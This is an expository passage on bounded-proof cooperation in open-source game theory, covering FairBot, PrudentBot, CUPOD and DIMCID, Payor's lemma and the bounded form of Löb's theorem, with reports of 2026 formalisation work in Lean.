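Line 4 requires PA to prove that f grows fast enough, and it isn't enough for this to be true. Let p[k] state that PA has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than k symbols, and let f(k) be k if p[k] is true and 0 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, f(k) is always k. PA also proves the assumption, because if p[k] were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. But PA can't prove that p[k] is true for all large k, since it would then prove its own consistency.

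In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem, and that Critch corrected the hypothesis in July 2026. Levine calls the growth requirement "internal domination".

### FairBots with equal and unequal limits

FairBot_k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so PA proves □_k p[k] → p[k] for every k. Here f(k) = k, which grows fast enough, so two copies of FairBot_k cooperate when k is large.

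When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly expected the search to run out and the programs to defect. A common reason was that each proof would have to contain a proof about the other program, and so on forever. The sentence S[k] avoids this regress by referring to itself.

Suppose FairBot_m meets FairBot_n, and m is the smaller limit. If "both cooperate" has a proof slightly shorter than m, each agent finds a proof that the other cooperates, so m replaces f(k) in the theorem. The proof has to mention both limits, so m must be well above lg n, but n can still be exponentially larger than m. Critch raises each agent's limit by an amount that grows with the length of its opponent's code. Any two agents whose original limits are above a certain threshold then cooperate.

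If one agent's proof-length limit is too small, raising the other's does not make them cooperate. FairBot_10 defects against everybody because it can't prove anything relevant in ten symbols. A FairBot with a limit of a billion symbols therefore cannot prove that FairBot_10 cooperates, so it defects too.

No one knows how large the limits must be. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the case f(k) = k for a system based on PA, and the proof was checked with the program Lean. The paper proves that the cost of checking a proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, rather than assuming that the cost is proportional to length. This bound is enough because the theorem only requires checking proofs far shorter than k. If g(k) is (lg k)^2, however, the bound on the checking cost is about (lg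 k)^32, which exceeds k until k reaches 2^256. FairBots may cooperate at much lower limits, but this argument doesn't show it. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, mostly written by Claude models. About 96,000 of them prove the bound on the resources needed for checking (line 3 above).

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without that line. His lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. Each line is a theorem of PA:

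1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by P1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the proof needs neither P3 nor an added self-referential sentence. The self-reference is in the agents themselves. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Andrew Critch applies the lemma to a group. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each agent cooperate if PA proves □x → x. The assumption of the lemma then follows from the agents' source code, so they all cooperate. Critch estimates that these proofs are about three times more efficient than proofs that use Löb's theorem.

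*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever its cooperation is provable (□x → x). Each agent cooperates because it can verify that the group is trustworthy.

If the agents can search all proofs, it makes little difference whether they use Payor's condition, □(□x → x), or FairBot's, □x. PA can itself prove Löb's theorem, so the two conditions are equivalent, and the agents cooperate exactly when PA proves that everyone does. *Is there only one FairBot?* likewise finds that the conditions are equivalent.

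Limits on proof length make a difference. Suppose each agent cooperates if □_k(□_j x → x), where j is slightly smaller than k. Line 2 then adds only a few symbols to a proof of x. A single proof establishes line 4 for all k, so applying it to a particular k takes only a constant multiple of lg k symbols. The agents therefore cooperate for large k, and this argument doesn't depend on how much work it takes to check a proof.

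But the gap between j and k must not be too large. If one member of the group is DefectBot, x is false, and □_j x → x means that x has no proof of at most j symbols. PA can prove this by checking every candidate proof. If k is large enough for that proof, the agent finds it and cooperates with DefectBot, so a longer search makes the agent exploitable even though its axioms are sound.

### Proving that a search fails

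PrudentBot needs this kind of proof to show that a FairBot defects against DefectBot, which is why the original uses PA+1 for its second test. With length limits, PA is enough, but the proof may be too long to find.

Duclaux and colleagues show that when a proof search fails, there isn't always a short proof that it failed. Their example is a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so if PA is sound, the search fails and the program defects. "The program defects" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

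PrudentBot's case depends on how many symbols PA needs to prove that none of its own proofs with at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε, for some fixed ε above 0. Whether about n symbols are enough appears to be an open problem. The answer also determines whether DefectBot can exploit Payor's agents when j is just below k.

Critch and colleagues had asked whether a length-limited PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the limit k for both tests. It defects against DefectBot and exploits CooperateBot, as it should. Whether it cooperates with FairBot_k, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the open problem. If the short proofs exist, both sides cooperate, and otherwise both defect.

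In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a reader suggests that adjusting the proof limits might be enough to make PrudentBot work. This is enough if the second test has a much higher limit K, such as 2^(100k).

1. If PA had a contradiction with about k symbols, a search up to K would find a proof of anything, including that the opponent defects against DefectBot.
2. If PA has no such contradiction, going through all the short candidates gives a proof of at most K symbols that the opponent's first test fails against DefectBot. The opponent therefore defects against it.
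3. The second test succeeds in both cases. PA can prove this for all large k at once, without knowing which case holds, so each particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols.
4. Only the first tests remain, and they succeed for large k as they do for two FairBots.

When two PrudentBots have different limits, each one's second limit must be far above the other's first limit. This matches LaVictoire's condition for PrudentBots with different theories, which requires each agent's second theory to prove that the other's first theory is consistent.

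The post attempts to build a PrudentBot from Payor's condition without a stronger system, but runs into the same difficulty. Showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires assuming consistency, and that assumption has to be available within PrudentBot's own reasoning about FairBot.

### Agents that cooperate by default

CUPOD_k cooperates unless it has proof that its opponent defects, and it never exploits anybody. For large k, two copies of CUPOD_k still defect against each other, although CUPOD_k looks friendlier than FairBot_k. The proof is the same as for two FairBots, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". If k is too small for any proof, the two CUPODs cooperate, so a longer search makes them defect, whereas it makes two FairBots cooperate.

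Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot_k plays CUPOD_k, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, but a proof system may treat the symbols for cooperation and defection differently. Duclaux and colleagues use a system whose axioms make one action 0 and the other 1 without specifying which. Exchanging the two actions throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. This means the two programs' searches succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions. FairBot can't cooperate with a defector, so the conjecture holds in this system for every k.

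This argument requires equal limits. If FairBot_m plays CUPOD_n and one limit is exponentially larger than the other, the result changes.

| Limits | FairBot_m | CUPOD_n |
|---|---|---|
| m far larger than n | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| m equal to n | Defects | Defects never proved, so cooperates |
| n far larger than m | Defects | Defects |

The agent with the lower limit would have to prove that the other agent's search fails before it could act against its default. Friedman and Pudlák's bound implies that this proof would be too long for it, so it takes its default action. The agent with the higher limit can check every proof within the lower limit and so prove that the other agent takes its default action. If FairBot has the higher limit, it finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and if CUPOD has the higher limit, it finds a proof that FairBot defects. As in the agent simulates predictor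 problem, the stronger party responds to what the weaker one is bound to do.

Critch and colleagues also overlooked a self-fulfilling proof in one of their examples. Their agent DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against every opponent once its proof-length limit is large enough, including CooperateBot, with which they state it cooperates. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the quoted sentence, because its first part would be false, and DIMCID would then defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect. This also settles another of their open problems, since FairBot_k and DIMCID must both defect.

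Duclaux and colleagues analyzed all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against a copy of itself, with the same large limit for both players. They settled 69, and the other nine depend on whether there is a short enough proof that a search fails.

Even a short proof may take too long to find, because trying all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that two FairBots could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof of cooperation first. They ask how much two such programs could differ and still cooperate on an ordinary computer.
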